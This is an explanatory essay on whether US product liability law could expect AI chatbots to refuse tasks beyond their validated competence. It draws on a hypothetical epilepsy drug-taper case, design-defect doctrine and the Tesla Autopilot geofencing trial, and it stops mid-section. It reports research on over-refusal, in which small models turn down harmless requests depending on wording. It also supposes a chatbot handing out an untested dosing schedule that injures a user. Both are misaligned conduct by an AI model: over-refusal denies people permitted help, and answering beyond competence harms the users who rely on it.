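# When should an AI system be legally expected to refuse tasks outside its validated competence?

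## The question and the law behind it

General-purpose AI systems are chatbots and agents that run on large language models and accept many kinds of tasks. People ask them about medicine, law, money and machinery, and usually get an answer, whether or not anyone has checked that the system handles that kind of question well. When an answer leads to an injury in the United States, the injured person may sue under product liability law, which makes companies pay for harm from defective products. Courts have not settled whether a system's failure to refuse counts as a defect.

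Suppose a woman with epilepsy takes lamotrigine, a common anti-seizure drug, and has had no seizure for three years. She asks a general-purpose chatbot for a schedule to come off the drug, and it gives her a weekly one with doses. She follows it, has a seizure, falls and breaks her hip. What could the chatbot have been legally expected to do?

Even a plausible schedule could have been wrong for her, because a chatbot that asks the woman nothing cannot fit the schedule to her. In the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for lamotrigine, revised in August 2020, the manufacturer advises against stopping abruptly and recommends a taper of at least two weeks, cutting the dose by about half each week. Valproate, another anti-seizure drug, more than doubles the concentration of lamotrigine, and a patient who stops valproate as well will clear lamotrigine faster. Researchers have also used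 much slower tapers than the label's minimum. Terman, Slinger and colleagues (2023), in *Variation in seizure risk increases from antiseizure medication withdrawal*, pooled two randomized trials with a set of patient records. Doctors in one trial lowered doses about every four weeks, and in the other by roughly a fifth every other week. According to *Risk factors of recurrence after drug withdrawal in children with epilepsy*, the right length for a taper remains unclear, and Italian guidelines leave it to an assessment of the patient. The review *Adverse effects of antiseizure medications* treats close medical supervision as essential, because withdrawal can cause status epilepticus, a prolonged seizure that can kill.

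### Refusing for lack of competence

A system's validated competence is the set of tasks and conditions for which tests have shown that it performs to a stated standard. If the chatbot's developer has tested it only on examination questions about epilepsy, tapering schedules for real patients lie outside its validated competence, even if the schedules it writes are excellent. A competence-boundary refusal means declining a task, or handing it to someone qualified, because nobody has shown that the system does it reliably.

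Chatbots already refuse many requests for a different reason. Developers train them to refuse requests for help with weapons, fraud or self-harm, where a correct answer would do the damage. The woman with epilepsy wants nothing harmful, and the danger to her is an incorrect answer. As a model gets better at chemistry, the case for refusing to help with a nerve agent gets stronger, while the case for refusing a chemistry question because the answer may be unreliable gets weaker.

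Training in the first kind does not reliably produce the second either. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) reports a test of four small models on harmless requests from OR-Bench, a collection designed to detect over-refusal, or refusing what the system could have answered correctly and safely. The models refused more often when the researchers preceded a request with an unverifiable claim of authority, and the shift was much weaker in German than in French. The claim did not make the tasks harder, so these refusals depended on the wording of the request and had little to do with ability. The finding covers only small models, but it is a reason not to take a chatbot's frequent refusals as evidence that it refuses tasks beyond its competence.

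Refusal is also the strongest of several things a chatbot could do, and a company's lawyers will argue that something weaker was enough.

| Response | With the lamotrigine request | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Gives the schedule with a notice that it may be wrong and that withdrawal can cause seizures | She reads the notice and follows the schedule |
| Asking for facts | Asks about her dose, other drugs and seizure history before giving a schedule | She leaves something out, or the chatbot misuses what she tells it |
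| Referral | Gives the schedule and tells her to have a doctor approve it first | She skips the doctor |
| Partial answer | Explains why people taper and what affects the pace, without doses | She works out the doses herself |
| Refusal | Declines to produce a schedule and directs her to her doctor | She cannot get an appointment and stops the drug at once |

The categories overlap. A chatbot that gives a referral instead of the schedule has in effect refused, while one that adds a referral to the end of the schedule has done little more than warn her. In a lawsuit, the parties will often dispute which of these responses the company owed her, and a jury could find that the chatbot should have asked about other drugs without finding that it should have refused.

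### American product liability in outline

Product liability is mainly state law. It is part of tort law, the largely judge-made rules on compensation for wrongful injury. Nineteenth-century courts mostly allowed claims only from people who had a contract with the seller. According to a Lawfare essay, courts began to drop this requirement in the early twentieth century with *MacPherson v. Buick*, after which other injured people could sue a careless manufacturer.

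Because each state has its own rules, lawyers use a shared reference, the Restatements of the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and professors. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of an open casebook, reprints the two that are relevant here. Section 402A of the Second Restatement, which the Institute endorsed in 1965 and most states adopted, makes a commercial seller liable for physical harm from a defective and unreasonably dangerous product, even if the injured person did not buy it. The Third Restatement of 1998 covers anyone in the business of "selling or otherwise distributing" products, wording that matters for free chatbots.

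The American Law Institute treats its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* as superseding section 402A, but the newer text binds no court until a state's judges adopt it. The policy newsletter Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes the Third Restatement as guidance for judges that is "often effectively treated as statute", which is too strong for some states. According to *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law*, Minnesota's rules are largely similar to the Third Restatement's, but the state has not adopted every position. California does not require a plaintiff (the injured person who sues) to prove that a badly designed product was "unreasonably dangerous", a phrase central to section 402A.

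No Restatement deals with AI. In 2024 the American Law Institute instead announced a Principles project on civil liability for AI. According to an interviewer for Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a Restatement synthesizes existing case law, whereas a Principles project can look further ahead. Mark Geistfeld, a New York University law professor and one of the project's two leaders, explained in The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that there were too few decided cases to restate. He also listed the general-purpose nature of many AI systems among the features likely to raise hard questions. The project covers property damage and bodily injury, such as a broken hip, but not money lost through bad legal advice. It is unfinished, and the Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* lists a meeting on a draft for June 26, 2026.

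A product liability claim can be based on negligence or strict liability. Negligence depends on whether the company took reasonable care, while strict liability concerns the product itself and applies under section 402A even where the seller "has exercised all possible care". In California a plaintiff may argue both at once. The state's model jury instruction on negligence, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1220. Negligence* (2025), requires the same proof as strict liability, plus proof that the defect resulted from the defendant's negligence.

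In design claims, strict liability and negligence differ less than their names suggest. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) notes that courts may judge a design strictly or through an inquiry that resembles negligence and considers alternative designs. The Minnesota study concludes that negligence principles now control design and warning cases. Under strict liability, a company that tested its chatbot with great care could still lose, but the plaintiff will have to criticize the design rather than point only to the injury.

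All of this assumes that the software is a product. Harm from a service usually leads to a negligence claim, and courts long held that software was either a service or a means of conveying ideas. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) reports that some courts have recently begun to treat an application, or some of its functions, as a product when the developer designed it, sold it to a mass market and controlled the feature that allegedly caused the harm. They are warier of claims about the ideas or expression that software delivers, partly because the First Amendment protects speech. A tapering schedule is text, so the woman's lawyers have good reason to focus more on the missing safeguard than on the schedule's wording.

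### The three kinds of defect

Courts have widely accepted the Third Restatement's division of defects into three kinds:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design. One truck leaves the factory with a faulty bolt, or (to translate this into software) one server runs a chatbot without the safety filter that its developer meant to install.
- A design defect lies in the plan itself, so every unit shares it.
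- A warning defect is a lack of adequate instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk.

The woman's chatbot worked as its developer intended and gave other users the same kind of answer, which rules out a manufacturing defect. She could bring a failure-to-warn claim, but a warning would have left the schedule on her screen. Her lawyers will therefore argue that the design was defective under whichever test her state applies, because the developer left out a safety feature, much as a manufacturer might sell a saw without a guard.

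She could still add the warning claim. *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (Judicial Council of California, 2025) would require her to show that the risk was known or knowable from generally accepted science, that ordinary consumers would not have recognized it, and that the company failed to warn adequately. A company will reply that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. That may be true in general, but an ordinary user might not recognize this mistake in a neat table of doses. Drug makers normally direct their warnings to the prescribing doctor, whom the law treats as acting in the patient's place. A patient who takes her schedule from a chatbot has no one to receive the warning on her behalf.

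### What the plaintiff must prove, and to whom

The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1201. Strict Liability* (2025) lists the elements of a manufacturing defect claim in California, which follow the usual structure. The defendant must have made, distributed or sold the product, and the product must have had the defect when it left the defendant's hands. The plaintiff must have been harmed, and the defect must have been a substantial factor in causing that harm.

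Even the first item can be contested, since the developer that trains a model and the deployer that builds it into an app may be different companies. Gabison and Xian write that an injured person can claim against any party in the supply chain. In failure-to-warn cases, however, California courts have been lenient with suppliers of versatile parts and materials, such as valves and sand, who cannot become experts in every finished product that might contain them. A developer that sells access to a bare model will want to argue that it is like these suppliers. The comparison is much weaker when the same developer offers the public a finished chatbot under its own name.

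Causation may be the hardest part of the woman's case, because people with epilepsy can have seizures on any schedule. Terman and colleagues studied 1,626 seizure-free patients and estimated the chance of another seizure within two years at 43% for those who stopped their drugs and 21% for those who continued. Stopping therefore accounts for about half of the seizures among people who stop (22 of every 43). Within the first year, the figures are 32% and 13%, so the share is about three-fifths. A civil plaintiff must normally show that her account is more likely than not to be true, and these averages narrowly support the woman's.

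These figures help her only if a refusal would have kept her on the drug. If she would have gone to a neurologist and still stopped, but at a better pace, she would need evidence that the pace made the difference. The figures don't provide that, because they compare stopping at any pace with continuing. The added risk also varied from 7 to 37 percentage points between patients, so experts for each side could dispute it. Warning claims raise the same difficulty. In California, a company is not liable if the injury would have happened despite an adequate warning.

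The company can also blame the woman. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1207A. Strict Liability* (2024), a plaintiff's own negligence reduces her damages. Misuse defeats a strict liability claim completely only if it was unforeseeable and the sole cause of the injury. The misuse defense looks weak here, since the Congressional Research Service notes that the public may ask general chatbots health questions even when nobody promotes the chatbots for that purpose.

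Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 5000. Duties of the Judge and Jury* (2026), the judge states the law and the jury decides the facts. The judge decides whether a company owed the plaintiff a duty of care, while the jury usually decides whether a warning was adequate. The jury often also decides whether a design was defective, if the judge finds enough evidence for reasonable people to disagree. A legal expectation that chatbots refuse certain tasks could therefore emerge unevenly, with one jury finding a defect where another does not. Much would depend on the test of defectiveness the judge gives the jury, which is not the same in every state.

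## What courts ask when a safety feature was left out

Courts use two main tests when a company has left out a safety feature. One compares the product with what ordinary consumers expect, and the other weighs the danger of the design against the cost of making it safer. States have adopted one test, the other, or a mixture. Most of the precedents concern machines and protective equipment, but *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that general tort rules like these can handle AI without new statutes.

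### What an ordinary consumer expects

The consumer-expectations test comes from an official comment on section 402A of the Second Restatement. Under that comment, a product is unreasonably dangerous if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect, given what the community generally knows about it. Courts now usually ask whether the product performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. The plaintiff does not have to show how the manufacturer should have designed it.

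In Florida's leading case, William Aubin supervised building work in the early 1970s and breathed dust from drywall compounds containing Union Carbide's asbestos. He later developed mesothelioma, an incurable cancer. He testified that he had not expected normal use of the compounds to release dangerous dust, and his lawyer offered no alternative design. An appeals court applied the Third Restatement and overturned his $6.6 million judgment. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide Corporation*, Pariente (2015) restored it for the Florida Supreme Court. She reasoned that manufacturers create the image that persuades people to buy a product, so courts should consider the expectations manufacturers have created.

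However, consumers may have no idea how safe a company could have made a complicated product. They also expect the dangers they can see, so an obviously hazardous product may pass the consumer expectations test. Pariente acknowledged that manufacturers have sometimes asked courts to apply the test for this reason in cases about tobacco and other obvious dangers. Under the test, a court is more likely to find a duty to refuse if the company has promoted its chatbot as a source of health advice, and less likely to if ordinary users already expect its health answers to be unreliable.

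### Weighing the danger against a safer design

Under section 2(b) of the Third Restatement, a design is defective when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and its omission leaves the product "not reasonably safe". Consumer expectations are no longer a separate test. They are one of the factors that comment f lists for judging the alternative:

- the size and probability of the foreseeable harm
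- the instructions and warnings that come with the product
- what consumers expect, including expectations that marketing has created
- the alternative's effects on production cost, durability, maintenance, repair and appearance
- the range of products left for consumers to choose from

A plaintiff doesn't need to show an alternative design in a few cases, such as when the product's design violates a safety statute or regulation or is "manifestly unreasonable". A manifestly unreasonable design is so dangerous and so nearly useless that no reasonable person who knew the facts would choose it. General-purpose chatbots are too useful to meet that definition. Section 2(b) therefore favors the company unless the plaintiff can describe a refusal mechanism that would have worked.

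Negligence law does the same weighing with the Hand formula, which comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In that case, a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the employee responsible for it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of keeping someone aboard (B) with the probability that the barge would break away (P) multiplied by the loss if it did (L). Under the formula, an owner who omits a precaution is negligent if B < P × L.

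To apply the formula to a design, one compares the product with and without the safety feature. If P₀ and L₀ are the probability and size of the loss under the existing design, and P₁ and L₁ are the same quantities under the safer one, the omission is unreasonable when

B < P₀L₀ − P₁L₁

Here B includes lost usefulness as well as money. The product's total value is not part of the comparison, so a very useful product can still fail the test. The formula favors refusal for tasks where errors are common and severe and where users would lose few good answers.

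The Hand formula and the risk-utility test involve much the same calculation but can differ on what the company needed to know. A negligence claim depends on the risks a reasonable company would have recognized at the time. In strict liability cases, some states let the jury judge the design with hindsight. The Third Restatement limits the inquiry to foreseeable risks, and Pariente objected that this limit brings negligence back into strict liability.

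### California's rule and the division among states

Ray Barker was lifting lumber with a high-lift loader on sloping ground when coworkers saw the load tip and shouted at him to jump. Falling lumber struck him as he scrambled away. The loader had no seat belts, no roll bar and no outriggers (arms that steady some machines against the ground). The manufacturer's experts said seat belts would have made it harder to escape in an emergency, and the jury found for the defense.

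In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (Tobriner, 1978), the California Supreme Court reversed and held that a plaintiff can prove a design defect in either of two ways. She can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that its design caused her injury. If she takes the second route, the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. The court put that burden on manufacturers because they know most about the feasibility and cost of alternatives. The jury may judge the design in hindsight and consider the gravity and likelihood of the danger, the feasibility and cost of a safer design, and that design's drawbacks for the product and the consumer.

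Under the California Court of Appeal's *Perez v. Spa* (2010), the burden shifts to the defendant only after the plaintiff offers evidence that she was using the product in an intended or foreseeable way, and that the design or a missing safety device frustrated her ability to avoid injury. That shift can matter a great deal. In the same court's *Pietrone v. American Honda Motor Co* (1987), the trial judge sent the design claim to the jury although the plaintiff had not produced his additional evidence on alternative designs, and Honda presented no defense. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the state's supreme court reserved the consumer-expectations test for products whose minimum safety jurors can judge from everyday experience, and left more technical disputes to the risk-benefit test. The shifted burden strongly favors a plaintiff who says a chatbot should have refused, because the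 company must then justify letting the chatbot answer.

Other states combine the tests differently:

| State | How a jury judges the design | Must the plaintiff show an alternative? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Consumer expectations, or risk against benefit with the burden on the manufacturer | No |
| Florida | Consumer expectations, with risk-utility also in the standard jury instructions | No, but either side may offer evidence on it |
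| Massachusetts | A balance of the five factors from *Barker* | Yes, according to a 2026 federal appeals ruling |
| Minnesota | Largely by negligence principles | Not as part of her initial case |
| New York | A balance of seven factors, including usefulness, cost and the user's awareness of the danger | Generally, she must show that a safer design was feasible |

The Minnesota entry follows Steenson's *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* (1998). Florida's position is less settled than *Aubin* suggests. According to Faegre Drinker (2020), a Florida appeals court later ruled that a trial judge could give the jury only the risk-utility test in a case about a complex medical device.

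Lawyers also disagree about which rule most states follow. In *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*, Henderson and Twerski defend the alternative-design requirement they wrote into the Third Restatement as the majority position, and consider consumer expectations unworkable as a standalone test. Pariente relied on an old survey, from 1996, that found only three states with an absolute requirement under judge-made law and five more with one by statute. Some of the disagreement probably depends on whether people count formal rules or the evidence that wins cases. Pennsylvania's supreme court rejected the requirement but accepted that an alternative design may often be a plaintiff's most persuasive evidence.

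The rule matters most before trial. Clune (2024) defends the consumer-expectations test partly because judges applying the Third Restatement can dismiss a case on summary judgment, before a jury can weigh the factors. A plaintiff whose lawyers cannot afford an expert on language models might reach a jury in Florida but lose before trial in a state that requires proof of a reasonable alternative design.

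### What makes an alternative feasible

Carlos Osorio was cutting wood for a floor in 2005 when his hand slipped into the blade of a $179 Ryobi table saw. His lawyers argued that the saw should have had SawStop, a mechanism that detects contact with flesh, stops the blade immediately and pulls it down into the saw. SawStop's inventor had presented the mechanism to Ryobi in 2000, and he testified that it would add less than $150 to the price of a saw.

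Ryobi objected that the mechanism would make a cheap, portable saw heavier and much more expensive. Wet wood could trigger it even when nobody had touched the blade, and the parties disputed whether such a small saw could absorb the force of the sudden stop. The jury still awarded $1.5 million. Writing for a federal appeals court, Torruella (2011) upheld the verdict in *Osorio v. One World Technologies, Inc*. He left cost, weight and feasibility for the jury to balance, and did not think any of them defeated the claim by itself.

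The Hand formula illustrates what the jury had to weigh. If one injury costs $1.5 million, a $150 device pays for itself once it prevents more than one injury for every 10,000 saws, leaving aside the extra weight and the false alarms. Torruella did not require Osorio to prove anything this exact. His ruling favors a duty to refuse, even where refusals are burdensome and sometimes block requests the system could have handled, if a jury finds the extra safety worth it.

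None of the major manufacturers had adopted SawStop. Osorio alleged that each held back because if one adopted it, the others would face greater liability. Courts had long refused to treat common practice as decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast. With working radios, the crews could have heard weather reports and taken shelter, but few owners supplied them. Judge Hand found the tugs unfit for the voyage and wrote of such precautions that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission." Otherwise an industry could lower its legal obligations if its members all neglected safety. Common practice is still evidence, since competitors may have avoided a device because it works badly. But a developer could not win just by showing that every rival's chatbot would also have answered.

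Lawyers often use "state of the art" to mean the safest design that was technically achievable when the company sold the product. An alternative design must have been possible by then, although it need not have been on the market. If researchers invented a way to detect unreliable answers only after a company sold its chatbot, this rule protects the company from being faulted for leaving it out.

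A jury must also consider any new danger the alternative design would create. Tobriner gave the example of a car whose fuel tank exploded in a collision. Moving the tank might have prevented that explosion but increased injuries in more common accidents. The same reasoning helps a chatbot company if people the chatbot turns away tend to do something worse, such as suddenly stopping a drug.

A manufacturer raised a similar objection in a recent case about an interlock, a device that keeps a machine from running in unsafe conditions. In 2018 Luis Prieto entered a gap, no more than a foot wide, between two parts of a laser-cutting system. A coworker who did not see him started the machine, and a descending steel beam crushed him. His estate's expert said the manufacturer should have put a pressure-sensitive mat in the gap to stop the machine, and an emergency stop within reach. The manufacturer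 replied that these devices would make the gap seem safe and so encourage workers to enter it.

A trial judge dismissed the estate's claims, but the same federal appeals court that decided *Osorio* revived the design claim in *Alicea v. Cincinnati Incorporated* (Aframe, 2026). The court ruled that a jury should decide whether the devices would create false security, and it did not find the design defective. Aframe also stated that a Massachusetts plaintiff must show an available modification that reduces the risk "without undue cost or interference" with the product's performance. That is stricter than *Osorio*, where Torruella suggested that some plaintiffs might win without showing an alternative.

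The estate lost its separate claims about a missing side barrier because nobody knew how Prieto had entered the gap. But the expert said the mat would have stopped the machine whichever route he took. *Alicea* therefore favors a plaintiff who argues that the chatbot should have refused the dangerous request when it was made, since she need not show how she came to rely on the chatbot.

### When the buyer chose less protection

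Jimmy Linegar, a Missouri state trooper, was wearing a bullet-resistant vest when a man shot him during a traffic stop in 1985. The vest stopped all five bullets that hit it. The fatal bullet entered his side, about three inches below the armpit, where the front and back panels did not meet. A jury decided the vest was defective because it left his sides exposed, and awarded his family $1.5 million.

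In *Linegar v. Armour of America, Inc*, Bowman (1990), writing for a federal appeals court, reversed the verdict against the vest's manufacturer. The gap in the vest's coverage was obvious to the Highway Patrol when it chose the vest and to anyone who put it on, so no ordinary wearer would have expected protection there. The design was also cheaper and cooler than a wrap-around vest and allowed more movement, which made officers more likely to wear it. One trooper testified that he still wore the older style with his summer uniform after the Patrol had issued him a wrap-around vest. Bowman warned that liability could drive manufacturers to sell only the most protective style, leaving some officers with no vest at all. The decision favors the company when the product's limits are plain to see. A chatbot's limits may be harder to see, because it can write a dosing schedule as fluently as a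 recipe.

New York has a more precise rule for safety features that a buyer declines. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built* (1999), a case before the state's Court of Appeals, a reversing bus had severely injured a driver in her employer's parking yard. The manufacturer offered an automatic back-up alarm as an option, but the bus company's president had turned it down. He said the alarm "screams", and neighbors were already complaining about noise from the yard. He told drivers to sound the ordinary horn instead. The court did not let the jury consider the missing alarm.

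DiFiore later restated the three conditions for this exception in *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc.* The buyer must know the product thoroughly and know that the safety feature is available. The product must be reasonably safe without the feature in some normal uses. And the buyer must be in a position to weigh the benefits and risks of leaving the feature out, given how the buyer expects people to use the product.

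The buyer need not be the person at risk. In *Fasolas*, a rental company had bought a loader without an optional door, which cost roughly $800 to $1,000. A customer rented the loader and died when a small tree entered the open cab. Judge DiFiore ordered a new trial because the lower courts had wrongly treated the exception as unavailable to rental companies. In another case, however, a truck owner testified that he "didn't know" he could have bought a back-up alarm, and a New York court found a factual dispute.

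The exception could protect a developer that offers a setting to block medical dosing requests, if an informed hospital turns the setting off. It gives the developer little protection against a claim by a member of the public who never saw such a setting and could not have judged the risk.

### Misuse and warnings

*Barker* was sent back for another trial partly because the judge had told jurors to consider only the loader's "intended use", which excluded other foreseeable uses. Osorio had worked without the saw's blade guard or the fence that guides the wood, and his lawyers argued that users commonly removed both. The jury put 35% of the fault on him, but this did not reduce his award because he had also won on a warranty claim. In *Alicea*, Prieto's employer had previously reprimanded him for entering the gap. But his predecessor testified that operators sometimes had to go in to clear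 metal scraps, and Aframe considered this relevant to what the manufacturer should have foreseen.

Foreseeability has limits. Bowman thought it illogical to expect the vest's maker to anticipate that anyone would rely on it to protect parts of the body it didn't cover. In some states, a user who knows of a defect may also lose. In Massachusetts, for example, a user who knows of a defect and misuses the product anyway can lose a warranty claim entirely, even if the misuse was foreseeable. The foreseeable-use rule favors a duty to refuse when a company knows that people ask its chatbot for dosing schedules, even if its terms of use forbid such requests.

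A company may argue that it warned the user. A comment on section 402A allows a seller who gives an adequate warning to assume that people will read and follow it. Under the stricter comment l to section 2 of the Third Restatement, a company that can reasonably remove a risk through design should do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. People miss warnings, forget them or take a chance, while an interlock works even when no one is paying attention. After *Scarangella*, DiFiore pointed out that there was no evidence the bus driver had followed the instruction to sound the horn.

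Not every state accepts comment l. Kansas's supreme court rejected it because adopting it would also have meant requiring an alternative design. An obvious danger does not always excuse a poor design. In *Luque v. McLean*, which Tobriner cited in *Barker*, California's supreme court held that a jury could find a lawn mower defective because of an unguarded hole that any user could see. Where courts follow the stricter position on warnings, a disclaimer beneath a dosing schedule will not protect the company from liability if the system could practically have refused.

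### Why courts rarely condemn a whole category

Some plaintiffs offer no safer version of a product and argue that the whole category does more harm than good. Courts have generally rejected such claims, including one against cigarettes in *Kotler v. American Tobacco* (1990). Without an alternative, a jury has to decide whether people should be able to buy the product at all, and judges usually think legislatures should decide that. They also worry about removing choices that consumers value. In *Dreisonstok v. Volkswagenwerk* (1974), a federal appeals court refused to hold a Volkswagen microbus to the crash safety of a standard passenger car, because buyers had reasons to want a cheap vehicle with room for people and cargo.

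Ryobi made this objection in *Osorio*, arguing that the case really attacked all light, inexpensive table saws. Torruella disagreed because Osorio had proposed a specific alternative, which both sides had examined at length before the jury. A large enough change turns one product into another, so it is not always clear whether a plaintiff is proposing a safer version or attacking the whole category. A federal trial court in *Wasylow v. Glock* (1996) rejected a safer handgun design because it would have altered the gun's functional purpose.

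The rule favors the company against a demand that chatbots stop answering medical questions altogether. It is a weaker defense against a demand that they refuse to write withdrawal schedules. That narrower demand resembles the one in the Tesla Autopilot trial, where the plaintiffs wanted one driving feature confined to suitable roads.

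## The Tesla Autopilot trial and the objection that geofencing is impractical

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have used geofencing, which uses location and map data to disable a feature outside permitted places. Tesla had told owners to use its automated steering only on certain kinds of road, but its cars let them turn it on elsewhere. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the company had not faced a significant finding of liability over Autopilot in court when the trial began in July 2025. The following month, a federal jury in Miami awarded the plaintiffs about $243 million against Tesla. The case is probably the fullest courtroom test so far of whether a product should refuse to work outside its maker's stated limits.

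Much of the evidence appears in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida issued a few weeks before the trial. She decided which experts could testify and whether the plaintiffs had enough evidence to reach a jury. At that stage a judge reads disputed evidence in the plaintiffs' favor, so her conclusions are about what a reasonable jury could find.

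### The crash on Card Sound Road

Autopilot on the 2019 Model S combined cruise control that adjusts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in the center of its lane. Autopilot is a Level 2 system under the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) levels of driving automation, which the industry uses. At Level 2, the driver must keep watching the road and remains responsible for the car.

George McGee used Autopilot for most of his 100-mile commute between Boca Raton and the Florida Keys. On April 25, 2019, he was in Key Largo on Card Sound Road, an undivided, mostly unlit two-lane rural road. Off highways, the cruise control would not exceed 45 mph by itself, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph while the car kept steering. As he approached a T-intersection, he dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up.

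The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not sound an alert or brake. It hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died, and he suffered severe injuries. McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed.

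In the owner's manual, Tesla described Autosteer as "intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads". It also considered Autosteer unlikely to work as intended on hills, on sharp curves or near toll booths. Autosteer still engaged on Card Sound Road, which had all of these, as well as cross traffic, cyclists and pedestrians. Tesla supplied the manual only on the car's touchscreen, and the two sides disputed whether McGee had read it.

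### What the plaintiffs said was missing

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo relied on two experts. Alan Moore is a forensic engineer, and Mary Cummings specializes in autonomous systems and the safety of artificial intelligence. Bloom's order let them present several alleged defects:

| Alleged defect | What the plaintiffs wanted | Tesla's main answer |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot worked on unsuitable roads | A limit to the roads Tesla had designed it for | The driver decides where to use it |
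| Weak monitoring of the driver | Facial recognition to check attention, and week-long suspensions for inattentive drivers | The car already checked for hands on the wheel, as comparable cars did |
| No alert or braking | A warning or an automatic stop once the car had detected obstacles | Tesla had not designed the system to stop for the side of a parked vehicle |
| Inadequate warnings | Clearer warnings that drivers could find more easily | Everyone knows that a driver must watch the road |

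At trial, an expert on autonomous systems told jurors that Autopilot was defective because Tesla let drivers engage it on roads the company had explicitly not designed it for (Bolado, 2025, *Expert Calls Tesla Autopilot Defective For Lack Of Geofencing*).

Bloom dismissed a separate manufacturing-defect claim because nothing suggested that McGee's car differed from Tesla's intended design. The plaintiffs had asked her to wait, since courts might later treat mistakes in developing AI software as manufacturing defects. Her refusal supports treating a chatbot's missing boundary as a possible design defect.

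### Whether Tesla could have built the boundary

Moore did not call the design defective merely because drivers could misuse it. He argued that Tesla could easily have limited the misuse with what was already in the car:

- The navigation system could identify a road's class, curves and speed limit.
- The cruise control already had a 45 mph cap off highways, so the software treated roads differently according to type.
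- Autosteer already had an "unavailable" state, which Moore said Tesla could have used on Card Sound Road.
- Tesla already blocked Autosteer or cruise control when the seat belt was unfastened, a door or the trunk was open, the headlights were off, or the car was in trailer mode or traveling above 90 mph.

More damagingly, Cummings reported that Tesla's own expert had admitted the company could have confined Autopilot to its operational design domain (the conditions it was designed to work in) and had chosen not to. Tesla would mainly have had to change its software, whereas the saw maker in *Osorio* would have had to add a costly mechanism.

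The experts also pointed to competitors. General Motors sold a driver-assistance system, Super Cruise, that worked only on controlled highways, and Cummings said the same of a Ford system. Tesla replied that only GM could impose such a limit in 2019. The plaintiffs' lawyers listed Cadillac and General Motors as separate examples, but Cadillac is a GM brand and Super Cruise is one system. A single rival shows that a carmaker could build and sell a geofenced system, though not that most carmakers did.

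### The safety board's warning and the recall

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but cannot make rules for carmakers. In 2017, after investigating a fatal 2016 crash involving another Tesla on Autopilot, it sent recommendations to six carmakers, including Tesla. In recommendation H-17-41, it asked them to add safeguards limiting automated control systems "to those conditions for which they were designed". According to Bloom's order, Tesla did not respond.

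The plaintiffs argued that the board would not have recommended something technically impossible. That is a fair inference, but the controls already in the car are better evidence that the recommendation was feasible. The recommendation matters more as proof that Tesla knew about the danger two years before McGee's crash.

Tesla maintained that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which does regulate carmakers, had rejected the board's recommendations in a 2020 letter. But NHTSA's own investigation of Autopilot found that the system was easy to engage and took a high degree of control, which gave drivers confidence, while its safeguards did not do enough to keep them attentive.

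Tesla responded with a voluntary recall in December 2023 but still did not geofence Autopilot. Cummings thought the recall's remedy would probably have prevented McGee's crash, because the car would probably have suspended him from using Autopilot that day. Tesla can therefore argue that a fix less restrictive than a geofence was available. NHTSA weakened that argument when it opened another investigation into whether the recall was adequate, noting 20 crashes since the recall.

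### Was geofencing impractical?

The admission by Tesla's expert makes it hard to argue that geofencing was impossible in 2019. Tesla and its supporters rely more on arguments that the company had no duty to geofence, or that geofencing would have made the car worse.

Business groups supporting Tesla's appeal object in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that geofencing was not industry custom in 2019. They are probably right, since the clearest example of geofencing from that year comes from a single competitor. But Florida courts, like Judge Hand in *The T.J. Hooper*, do not treat industry practice as decisive.

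Tesla also called Super Cruise a poor comparison because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel, which requires more safety measures. The distinction has some force in general, since having a hand on the wheel is a check that hands-free drivers lack. It is less persuasive here because, by Tesla's own account, the car detected McGee's hands on the wheel during the 20 seconds before the crash, and he still missed the stop sign.

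#### The driver decides

Tesla argued that, under SAE guidance, the driver of a Level 2 car alone decides when and where to use its features. It said the plaintiffs were in effect complaining that Autopilot "does not prevent drivers from being irresponsible". Bloom answered that a user's discretion cannot always be the only safeguard. If it were, Tesla would have had no reason to block Autosteer when a door was open or the headlights were off.

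She also noted that, in the same SAE guidance, only a fully automated Level 5 system can operate without a limited domain. This point is less decisive because it confirms that Autopilot had limits but doesn't establish whether the car or the driver had to enforce them.

McGee's record makes it hard to rely on the driver. In three months of ownership he had 23 "strikeouts", in which the car shut off Autopilot for the rest of a trip after repeated warnings about inattention. He learned to get around this by pulling over and shifting into park and back into drive, and on average he had Autopilot running again within two and a half minutes. Tesla recorded these episodes but did not significantly restrict his use. When he crashed, he had already had one strikeout that day and was one warning away from another.

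#### What consumers expected

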